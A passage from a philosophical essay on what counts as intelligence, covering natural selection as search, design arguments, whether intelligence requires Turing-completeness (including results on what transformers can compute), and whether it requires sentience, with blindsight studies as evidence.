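This alone would make evolution a record of what has worked so far. But Watson and Szathmáry claim that selection can also change which new variants are likely to appear. Genes affect how other genes work, and selection acts on these connections. If two traits have repeatedly been useful together, organisms may evolve so that one mutation changes both. Many artificial neural networks learn associations in a similar way, by strengthening connections between units that are active together.

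Suppose that in every earlier version of the switch machine, the correct setting had the first two switches in the same position, the next two in the same position, and so on. If the switches become linked in pairs, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings to try instead of about a million. Even blind guessing then works about a thousand times faster, as long as the next machine follows the old pattern. If it doesn't, the links may make the correct setting unreachable.

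If Watson and Szathmáry are right, natural selection does more than try unrelated possibilities forever. But the learning they describe takes many generations, so Yudkowsky's point about inefficiency still largely holds. For example, a lineage could take ten thousand generations to link two traits, while a breeder might notice the connection in an afternoon.

Natural selection fails only the last clause of the practical criterion. It solves many kinds of problems, some of them unforeseen, but it does not represent or aim at the results. People who care mainly about what a process can produce may reasonably find this too strict. For most purposes, it still seems better to call natural selection a powerful optimization process without foresight, because someone who hears that it is "intelligent" will expect it to plan. A farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year should expect resistant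 insects, but need not worry that the insects will evolve in anticipation of a switch to a different one.

### Measuring the efficiency of a search

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose to measure biological intelligence by the efficiency of search. Their measure compares the cost of finding a solution blindly with the cost to the organism:

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

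A score of 0 means the organism does no better than blind search, and each additional point means it does ten times better. If every trial counts equally, someone who guesses the switch settings at random scores 0. Someone who changes one switch at a time and keeps the improvements scores log₁₀ (1,048,576 ÷ 59) ≈ 4.2, and someone who tests each switch once scores about 4.7.

Chis-Ciure and Levin give the example of the planarian, a small flatworm that can regrow lost parts. In water containing barium, which blocks the channels cells use to move potassium, planarians' heads disintegrate, but the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium. Levin thinks it unlikely that planarians met barium often enough in the wild to evolve a specific response, so their cells must somehow find a suitable change in the activity of relatively few genes among thousands. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that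 the worm does this roughly 10²¹ times more efficiently than blind search would, which gives it a score of about 21.

The calculation shows that the worm does not try combinations of genes at random. It shows less clearly whether the worm or evolution narrowed the options. Planarian cells may already have general ways of coping with disturbed salts, in which case evolution ruled out most of the combinations long before the experiment. The same difficulty arose with Betty the crow, whose hook looked more inventive before researchers knew what wild crows do with plant stems. If the worm chooses among a few hundred ready-made responses, comparing it with a blind search through every combination greatly exaggerates its achievement.

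The formula also gives high scores to things that do not search. A random walk along a line needs on the order of 10,000 steps to get 100 steps from its starting point. A ball rolling straight downhill covers the same distance in 100 steps, so it would score about 2. Deciding whether a process is searching requires other evidence, such as what happens when something blocks its way. Search efficiency is more useful for comparing two processes that both search.

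### Why an improbable result does not prove a designer

In 1802 the clergyman William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would conclude that someone had made it, and should conclude the same about living things, whose parts fit together even better. In a modern version based on probability, shaking a box of atoms would practically never produce a rabbit, so an intelligent being must have designed rabbits.

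Improbability alone cannot support this conclusion, because improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, yet tossing a coin 20 times always produces one such sequence. The mathematician William Dembski tried to avoid this problem in *The Design Inference* (1998) by also requiring the result to fit a pattern one can specify independently. Twenty heads in a row would fit such a pattern, and presumably a working eye would too.

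This deals with the coins but not with natural selection. As Yudkowsky says of the rabbit, nobody thinks that atoms assembled themselves into one by pure chance. A set of 100 switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and finding the right one by random guessing would take some 40 trillion years at a billion guesses a second. Changing one switch at a time at random and keeping only the improvements takes about 450 trials from a typical start, and requires no foresight. Someone who saw only the final setting and calculated the odds of guessing it would wrongly conclude that the person at the switches must have known the answer.

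The switches are an easy case because every correct change helps on its own. Biologists can investigate whether a series of useful steps led to a particular organ by comparing living species, fossils and genes. Calculating the odds that all the parts came together at once does not answer that question.

The inference to a designer also depends on how probable the result would be if there were one, so a low probability under chance is not enough. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagines a situation in which any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits, which chance would match once in 1,024 attempts, would then be evidence against an optimizer. Similarly, an arrow in the outer ring of a distant target may be better than most random shots, but it is a poor reason to think that a champion archer shot it. Paley faces this problem with the blind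 spot in the human eye, since it is hard to say how likely a designer would have been to put it there.

People can still infer design in some cases. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space with flexible superconducting cables that carry electricity extremely well. An observer could conclude that some optimization process had produced the cables without knowing what the electricity was for. To conclude that engineers had made them, the observer would also have to consider whether natural selection could have done it, and natural selection requires things that reproduce and vary. Paley was right to infer that the watch had a designer, because watches do not reproduce.

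## Whether intelligence requires Turing-completeness

A soap film computes very little, but some equally mindless systems can in principle carry out any calculation a computer can. Computer scientists call such systems Turing-complete. The practical criterion does not mention Turing-completeness. Several writers think this property is the source of human generality, or at least a condition for it. If they are right, the criterion leaves out something important.

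### Turing's machine

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. This required a definition of a mechanical procedure, so he described an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. A finite table lists, for every combination of state and symbol, what to write on the square, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or stop.

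A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only one working state. It starts at the rightmost digit and follows this table:

| Symbol read | Symbol written | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move left and read again |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

Given 1011 (eleven in binary), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the 0 before them to a 1, and stops. The tape now holds 1100 (twelve). With more states, a machine can treat the same symbol differently depending on what it has already read. Nobody has specified an exact step-by-step calculation that no Turing machine can perform, and most mathematicians assume nobody will.

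Turing also showed that a single machine, called the universal machine, can imitate any other Turing machine. The universal machine's tape holds the other machine's table, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine finds the row of the table that applies, makes the change given in that row, and repeats. It is slower than the machine it imitates, but it gets the same result. The table on the tape is a program in the modern sense. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time.

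Turing-completeness takes little machinery. *On Turing Completeness, or Why We Are So Many* (Casares, 2017) mentions universal machines with tables of fewer than 40 entries. The Intel 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on the market, had 2,300 transistors, and with enough external memory it could run any program that a modern computer can.

A Turing-complete system cannot solve every problem. Suppose a program could predict whether any given program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that applies this predictor to its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

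### Why nothing finite qualifies

Strictly speaking, no brain or computer is Turing-complete, because each has limited memory. This limit matters even in a simple task, such as checking whether a row of opening brackets is as long as the row of closing brackets that follows it.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 internal states and no tape. The first row can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 brackets, which is 1,001 possibilities, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. Say these are 312 and 745. If 312 closing brackets follow, the machine gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

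The same argument works for any finite number of states. A megabyte of memory can be in more than 2^8,000,000 states, but some row of brackets is still too long for it to check. The argument also applies to brains, because although voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously, noise limits how many levels a brain can reliably distinguish.

In practice, this hardly matters for brackets. A 64-bit counter can count past 18 quintillion, which would take about 585 years at a billion brackets a second. People therefore call an ordinary laptop Turing-complete in a looser sense, meaning that its rules would be sufficient with enough memory and time. Casares adds the proviso "save for time or tape limitations", and nearly everyone who calls the human brain Turing-complete relies on a similar one.

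### The argument for leaving the question open

Someone who uses the practical criterion can decline to say whether intelligence requires Turing-completeness. The case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited memory and time.
2. The practical criterion concerns what finite systems achieve with the memory and time they have.
3. Some Turing-complete systems pursue nothing.
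4. A system that falls short of Turing-completeness can still solve many kinds of problems.

Turing-completeness is not sufficient for intelligence if a Turing-complete system can lack goals, and it is not necessary if a system without it can solve many kinds of problems. A system can have one property without the other because Turing-completeness assumes unlimited resources, while intelligence in practice depends on what a system can do with limited ones. Each of these claims has serious opponents.

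### Rule 110 and an ideal fluid

Rule 110 is a rule for changing an endless row of cells, each of which contains a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

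The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110. If the row starts with a single 1, the five cells ending at that point go through 00001, 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. The pattern soon becomes complicated. Some small arrangements of cells travel along the row and change one another when they collide. Stephen Wolfram suspected in the 1980s that the rule was Turing-complete, and Matthew Cook later proved it by using these collisions to carry out the steps of a computation. The starting row encodes the program and must also contain a repeating pattern that continues forever on both sides.

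Rule 110 doesn't aim at anything. If someone changes a cell, the pattern develops from the altered row, and nothing brings it back toward any particular result. With enough work, a programmer could choose a starting row that makes the cells play good chess. That system would steer toward checkmate, but the chess program would be doing the steering. Being able to run such a program doesn't make the rule itself intelligent, because a different starting row would make the same rule do something else or nothing of interest.

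Fluids provide a more physical example. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas proved that a steady flow of an ideal fluid can be Turing-complete. Their fluid has no viscosity and fills a three-dimensional space with a specially constructed geometry. To run a program, one puts a particle at the point that encodes the program and its input, and lets the flow carry it. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the program stops. No real fluid could do this for every program, because one would have to place the particle with unlimited precision. Even the ideal fluid, though Turing-complete, is no more directed toward a goal than rainwater is.

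In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposes the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. The principle is a general conjecture about nature, and Cook's theorem confirms it for one case. If it is true, a storm or a turbulent stream is as computationally sophisticated as the human brain.

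In *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of the same book, Wolfram points out that people already say the weather has a mind of its own, and asks what human intelligence has that the weather lacks. He treats the obvious candidates, such as understanding language and solving puzzles, as specific features of human intelligence and asks whether there are more general ones.

The practical criterion requires a system to steer toward outcomes and to do so across a range of problems. A storm may be as hard to predict as a person, but it doesn't steer. When mountains deflect it, it carries on from wherever it ends up, whereas William James's Romeo, blocked by a wall, finds another way to Juliet. A storm's complicated motion doesn't make it a problem solver either. To plan a delivery route with a storm, somebody would have to arrange the air to represent the map and then work out which later arrangement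 represented the answer, which would be far harder than planning the route directly. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all systems whose behavior isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. This is a good reason not to define intelligence as sophisticated computation, because that definition might have to count the weather as intelligent.

### Could a lesser system be intelligent?

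In the strict sense, nothing that anyone has called intelligent is Turing-complete, so it is trivially true that a system that isn't Turing-complete can solve many kinds of problems. The claim is more interesting in the loose sense, which ignores limits on memory and time.

A system can lose Turing-completeness without losing any ability that someone could observe. If a program that people would agree is intelligent were changed to stop after 10^30 steps, it would not be Turing-complete even in the loose sense, because some calculations take more steps than that however much memory is available. But at a billion steps a second, a user would have to wait about 30 trillion years to notice the difference.

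A critic might reply that this program works only because it is a Turing-complete program with a part removed. That is a fair point, but the critic is now requiring that an intelligent system have a mechanism that can follow new procedures without being rebuilt, rather than that it be Turing-complete.

Casares argues that such a mechanism saves resources when there are many tasks. Suppose a separate device for each task takes 10 units of resources to build, while a programmable machine takes 200 and each program for it takes 1. Separate devices need fewer resources for 20 tasks (200 units against 220), but the programmable machine needs fewer for 23 (223 against 230), and its advantage grows with every further task. Casares applies this reasoning to brains. A species with few problems does well with fixed responses, but one with many benefits enormously if its members can adopt a new response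 without waiting for a genetic change.

This is a plausible explanation of why generality and programmability tend to go together. Casares goes further and argues that humans are the only Turing-complete species, and that this is why there are so many humans. A person who has understood Turing's paper can work through the table of any Turing machine by hand, with occasional slips. No other animal seems able to do this, and a species that cannot learn to count to arbitrarily high numbers cannot be Turing-complete.

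But following a written table requires language, so an animal without language would fail this test whatever its brain could compute. Casares considers whether a species might have a complete internal language that humans don't know about, but rules this out because such a species would show human levels of creativity. By the same reasoning, Casares guesses that Neanderthals were not Turing-complete, since their way of life stayed the same for more than two hundred thousand years. This reasoning is circular, because Turing-completeness can't independently explain creativity if creativity is also the evidence for Turing-completeness.

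The Intel 4004 is also a problem for this explanation, because it can work through any table but has no inventiveness. A New Caledonian crow cannot work through a table, but it can use a piece of wire to get a bucket out of a tube. By the practical criterion, the crow is much more intelligent than the 4004.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, challenges the distinction between limited and unlimited resources. In the interview *David Deutsch* by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that brains are Turing-complete hardware, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run, and people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch considers humans universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone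 can. He therefore disagrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who has suggested that aliens might understand things that humans never could, just as humans understand quantum mechanics and apes do not.

Commenters in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that a quantitative limit can amount to a qualitative one. They argued that humans cannot hold in mind a theory too large for any human memory, even if a larger memory would solve the problem. One commenter added that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a finite brain cannot acquire infinite memory.

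Another commenter distinguished computing a result from understanding it. The Ackermann function is a simple rule that produces enormous numbers. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and its value for 5 and 5 is too large to write down. Someone with an endless notebook and endless time could compute it and still not understand the result. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The commenter replied that some of the understanding may then belong to the man and pencil together.

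Deutsch can answer that understanding is also a computation, so a sufficiently enlarged brain could do that too. That may be right, but it is a claim about what people could become, and the practical criterion is for judging systems as they are. For example, if a hospital needs a surgeon tomorrow, it doesn't help to know that every applicant could eventually learn surgery.

Deutsch's position also separates Turing-completeness from intelligence. He tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made the necessary changes to its neurons. On this view apes have suitable hardware and lack only the program, so hardware cannot explain the difference between apes and humans. Casares says apes are not Turing-complete, but Casares is asking what an individual can be taught, while Deutsch is asking what its brain could be made to run.

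Deutsch (2019) argues that apes and the AI of the time lacked creativity, the ability to produce new guesses and criticise them. He says that revising probabilities is not enough, because it only adjusts or chooses among existing guesses. Patel suggested that a cat might have a limited form of this ability, since a cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump at the handle without ever having seen another cat do so. Deutsch replied that the program that gets cats onto branches could also work for door handles, just as a wolf can run through a forest it has never seen.

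Deutsch may be right about the cat, which may have been no more inventive than Betty the crow. But he counts only the creation of explanations, which a creature either can or can't do. Under the practical criterion, a cat gets some credit for using an old skill in a new way, whether or not it has a theory of how doors work.

### Ruthenis's threshold

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, like Turing-completeness. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness is fundamentally less capable than one that has it. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence has a similar threshold and that humans are above it.

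Ruthenis starts from how people model the world. They can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy or the market directly. Each level follows different rules from the one below, and nobody knows in advance what the next level will be like. An agent's mind is much smaller than the world, so it has to simplify in this way, and to do so reliably it must be able to model anything. Ruthenis concludes that people can model anything, at least with pen and paper, and that any other generally capable agent would need the same ability.

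In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis clarified that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. A general intelligence also needs a planning method that can use any model it constructs. For example, a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe can read the rules, think for an hour and then beat an opponent who moves at random. The person learns most of what they need by analysing the rules, before playing any practice games, even imagined ones.

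One reader pointed out that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low, as Rule 110 shows. If the threshold for cognition is similarly low, simple neural networks may have crossed it by about 1995 and improved only gradually since. Ruthenis replied in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that having a Turing-complete component is not enough, because the system must apply that power to the right kind of representations. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend much less on Turing-completeness and more on the link between modelling and planning. Nothing in Turing's mathematics implies that this link is all-or-nothing.

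The same reader noted that programmers had combined general-purpose computers with planning methods for decades without any sudden jump in ability. They thought that humans differ from other animals mainly in having language and culture, which let them accumulate useful concepts. Ruthenis answered that culture requires the special planning ability, since otherwise many more species would have developed culture.

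Another commenter accepted that a genuine Turing machine differs sharply from anything less, but only because it has infinite memory. Among real minds, the commenter saw a wide range of abilities, and any strict line seemed to exclude humans or to include most animals and language models. This is the most serious difficulty for Ruthenis, because humans are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, and the loose sense is broad enough to include a cheap microprocessor.

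When the first reader asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis predicted that octopuses would often succeed by methods that people could not understand at all. In fact, people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems, because octopuses evolved in the same orderly world as humans and faced problems such as finding food and avoiding predators. We would expect humans to understand their solutions even if human understanding had limits elsewhere.

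Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that language models had no fluid intelligence and adapted only in ways their training had prepared them for. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 make that claim very hard to defend for later models. Some models had intermediate scores, which is evidence against interpreting the rapid rise in scores as the crossing of a threshold.

### Hassabis and LeCun

Turing-completeness was also central to the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis as saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that every finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human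 brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind systems such as chatbots, "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun replied on X that a properly trained human with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing-complete, but objected that such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. Someone who carried out one step a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years for a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. LeCun compared this with two-layer neural networks, which, by a well-known theorem, can approximate practically any function but often need an absurd number of units to do so. Engineers therefore use more layers.

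Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues made a similar point two months later. They think it is far from obvious that a brain is even approximately Turing-complete, and they consider the question irrelevant to what people can do with finite memory, time and attention.

LeCun also offered a calculation to show how specialised humans are. It counts yes/no functions, which assign a yes or a no to every possible input. An input of two bits can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions. An input of n bits has 2^n possible values, so there are 2^(2^n) functions.

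The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries a 0 or a 1, then recognising a cat at a glance means computing a yes/no function of a million bits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, a number whose exponent has 301,030 digits.

LeCun assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses, or connections between nerve cells, and that each takes 32 bits to describe, for a total of 3.2 × 10^15 bits. There are therefore at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) distinguishable brains, and if each computes one function of its visual input, brains can compute at most that many functions. This is a vanishingly small share of all possible functions of that input, and LeCun concluded that humans are ridiculously specialised.

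The arithmetic is right, but it applies to everything finite. A system that N bits describe completely can be in at most 2^N versions, whatever it is made of:

| What is being counted | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| All yes/no functions of a million bits | About 2^(10^301,030) |
| Functions available to a brain, on LeCun's figures | At most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) |
| Functions available to a machine with a million times as many bits | At most 2^(3.2 × 10^21) |
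| Functions available to a machine with one bit for every atom in the observable universe | About 2^(10^80) at most |
| Functions that someone could define in a text of a billion characters, at 8 bits each | At most 2^(8 × 10^9) |

Even a machine made from the whole observable universe would compute almost none of the functions, so counting functions cannot show that humans are more specialised than anything else.

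Nearly all the functions in the total have no description short enough for anyone to write down, so nobody could set them as problems. The last line of the table shows that the functions somebody could define, even in a text as long as a thousand long books, are far fewer than LeCun's upper limit for the brain. People may still be unable to compute them all, since some short definitions lead to very long calculations. But counting alone gives no reason to think that human brains are too small for the problems people can state.

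LeCun makes a better argument elsewhere, with a thought experiment in which a device shuffles the fibres of a person's optic nerve, always in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, and a learning program that made no assumptions about which fibres were neighbours would do just as well as before. But LeCun expects the person would never learn to see properly, because the visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying similar signals.

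This compares the brain with another finite learner on a problem that has plenty of structure, so if the prediction is right, it would show real specialisation, but only for vision. A neuroscientist who recorded the shuffled signals could work out which fibres used to be neighbours from how often they were active together, and then write a program to put them back in order. People can often reason their way around a limitation of their senses, and under the practical criterion, that is part of their range.

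Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because it would count too many things as general. An Intel 4004 with enough memory is also an approximate Turing machine. Hassabis evidently requires more than this of AGI. A month after calling foundation models approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune reported. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he still placed AGI in the future, though possibly within five years.

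### What transformers can compute

Mathematicians have examined the claim about foundation models more precisely. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a text and produce the next token (a word or part of a word). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it produces each token in the same number of processing stages, however hard the question is.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot solve some simple problems in one pass, before it writes anything. For example, given five cups in a row and a list of swaps, it cannot work out where each cup ends up for lists of every length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown this on the assumption that two classes of problems are different, as most specialists believe. Their paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a modest increase in layers removes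 this particular limit, as long as the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, as people do on paper. *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Qian Li and Yuyi Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can then simulate any Turing machine. The model looks only at the most recent stretch of text, called its context window. Each new token joins the end of the window and the oldest drops off the front, so the window works like a queue. Computer scientists have long known that a device with a finite table and an unlimited queue is Turing-complete. Li and Wang showed that a transformer can implement the table, and that the window it needs is about as long as the tape the Turing machine would use.

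The proof assumes an idealised model. Its window must be as long as the problem requires, whereas every actual model has a maximum. It can write as many steps as it likes and makes no mistakes. Li and Wang also chose the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, to suit the proof, and did not show that training would find such weights.

Earlier proofs often relied on another simplification, hard attention, in which the network uses only the position with the highest score. Actual transformers use softmax attention, a weighted average over all positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Hongjian Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax attention, for models that also receive information about how far apart tokens are. The proof still assumes unlimited written steps and calculations precise enough to compare counts over texts of any length.

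The assumption about mistakes is the least realistic. A model that makes one uncorrected error in every 10,000 steps has a chance of 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44, of completing a million steps correctly. A person with pen and paper has the same problem, though Casares's allowance for slips obscures it. Both can do much better by checking their work, but no theorem about the architecture can establish how well a particular person or model checks.

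These theorems support Hassabis's description of foundation models as approximate Turing machines, as long as the models can write out their reasoning. They do not help distinguish a good model from a bad one, since two transformers of the same design can differ enormously in what they have learned. They also matter less now that many models can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer. Even a poor model then has access to a system that is Turing-complete in the loose sense, but it will still write the wrong program.

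## Whether intelligence requires sentience

Many people would hesitate to call a language model intelligent, however well it wrote programs, because they doubt that it feels anything. Several researchers in a survey by Højer and colleagues mentioned consciousness or self-awareness when they explained what intelligence involves. The practical criterion does not require sentience, which is a serious omission if intelligence depends on feeling.

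### Sentience, self-awareness and understanding

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure, and is often called consciousness. Philosophers usually follow Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a brick. Some writers use "sentience" more narrowly, for experiences that feel good or bad. In that sense, a creature that saw colours but had no good or bad feelings would be conscious but not sentient. This distinction matters a good deal in arguments about harm but rarely in arguments about intelligence.

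Self-awareness is the ability to think about oneself. A mouse with a sore paw can probably be in pain without having any thoughts about itself, while a computer can monitor its own temperature without, as far as anyone knows, feeling hot. Turing (1950) thought a machine could be the subject of its own thought in a modest sense, because he expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure.

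Understanding is a grasp of what something means or why it works. Teachers test it with questions. A pupil who has only memorised the formula for a triangle's area may be lost when the triangle is upside down. Whether understanding also requires experience is disputed. *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV holds that AI systems do not understand what they produce, because they lack the emotional and spiritual perspective in which people grow wise. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about following rules in an unknown language, is also about understanding rather than pain.

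### Three different claims

The claim that intelligence requires sentience may mean that "sentient" is part of the meaning of "intelligent", as "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor". An intelligent thing without feelings would then be a contradiction. Most people evidently don't use "intelligent" this way, even if a few do, since children easily follow L. Frank Baum's Oz books, which include such a character. Tik-Tok, a clockwork man Baum described in 1907, thinks, speaks and serves his owner loyally, and Baum keeps reminding the reader that he has no feelings. Tik-Tok is the opening example in Kyambadde's *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models* (2023), a philosophy thesis from the University of York.

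A story about an intelligent being without sentience cannot show that one could exist. People can use the word "bird" without knowing about hearts, and a child can imagine a bird with nothing inside it, but no real bird could live without a heart. Intelligence might likewise be impossible without sentience, for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the word.

A more cautious person may claim only that intelligence and sentience occur together in animals. All living birds have both feathers and beaks, but the extinct *Archaeopteryx* had feathers and teeth, with no beak. If sentience accompanies intelligence as beaks accompany feathers, the pairing is a result of how animals evolved, and we can infer little from it about what else could be intelligent.

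### Turing and Jefferson

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could easily signal emotions artificially, but could not feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

Turing called Jefferson's objection the argument from consciousness. He replied that, in its most extreme form, it implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, which Turing said makes communication difficult. Instead of constantly arguing about it, people have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to abandon it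 rather than become solipsists.

Turing also imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks why the first line compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day, and the machine answers that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "winter", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", a phrase that better describes a recording with a switch to turn it on.

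The examination is a good test of whether the machine understood the sonnet, which is part of what Jefferson demanded, but it would not reveal whether the machine had felt anything. Jefferson could also have denied that machines have feelings without falling into solipsism, for a reason that Turing did not consider. Other people have brains much like Jefferson's own, so he had good reason to think that they felt much as he did. This reason does not apply to a machine built from valves.

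That would still not have shown that machines cannot be intelligent. Jefferson also needed the premise that intelligence requires feeling, which he does not argue for in the passage Turing quotes. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could answer questions.

### The case for leaving sentience open

The practical criterion concerns what a thing achieves and whether it directs its behavior toward that result. People can observe both in a crow without knowing what it is like to be a crow.

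People cannot easily observe sentience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, points out that there is no definitive test for consciousness in AI, because researchers do not agree on which conditions are necessary or sufficient for it. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100. If the criterion for intelligence required sentience, people would have to resolve this disagreement before they could call any machine intelligent, and they would have a similar problem with bees.

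Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions of AGI by the range of tasks a system must handle and by whether it must do the tasks or learn them. They consider adding another dimension, from observable capability to subjective experience, but decide against it because requiring experience offers "no falsifiable test for engineering progress".

Something can be important even if nobody can test for it. Bacteria killed people in 1500, when nobody could detect them. Sentience might likewise affect which problems a system can solve. Any such effect will show up in the problems the system solves, so the criterion doesn't need to include sentience, whether or not the effect exists. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra feels anything can look at the same past scores, make the same prediction about its score on a new game, and then check it.

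Knowing whether a system is sentient could still help people predict how it will cope with untested situations, but they would need a way to detect sentience that doesn't rely on how well the system solves problems.

### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can use their eyes to do things while reporting that they see nothing. This part of the brain receives most of the signals from the eyes, and damage on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field, even though the eyes are healthy.

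In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported experiments with DB, a patient who was blind in part of his visual field. They flashed lights in the blind area and asked him to guess where each one had been. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how his guesses were only slightly better than chance when he answered by moving his eyes, but matched the lights closely when he pointed with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. Yet he reported no visual experience, according to *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022). Researchers use the term blindsight for this ability to respond to things without reporting any experience of seeing them.

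Two strokes, one on each side of the brain, left a patient known as TN clinically blind across his whole visual field. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* reports that he skilfully avoided the obstacles in a long corridor when Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk down it. According to an account from Hanover College, the researchers had told TN that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane. He agreed reluctantly, stepped around a box and a tripod, and did not know afterwards what he had avoided.

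If TN and DB really had no visual experience, people can use visual information without it. But some researchers think patients with blindsight do see very faintly and do not think of it as seeing. DB sometimes described "feelings" when something appeared in his blind area. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) reports that another patient, GY, was better at telling stimuli apart when he was more aware of them. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients reported at least occasional sight or sensation in the blind area, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials.

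Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested whether the way researchers ask the question makes a difference. Their patient, GR, was a 31-year-old woman left blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field by a haemorrhage. They showed her triangles, circles and squares and asked her to name each shape and say whether she had seen it. She reported not seeing 26 of the 33 shapes shown in the blind area, but named 12 of those 26 correctly. This looks like blindsight, but it is weak evidence on its own, because someone guessing among three shapes would get about 9 out of 26 right on average, and 12 or more right about one time in eight.

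The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers: not seen, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. On this scale, which GR preferred, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in the blind area as well as the healthy one. When they counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results nearly matched her earlier yes-or-no answers, so she had apparently been saying no to anything less than a clear image. Overgaard and colleagues conclude that she had poor conscious vision rather than unconscious vision.

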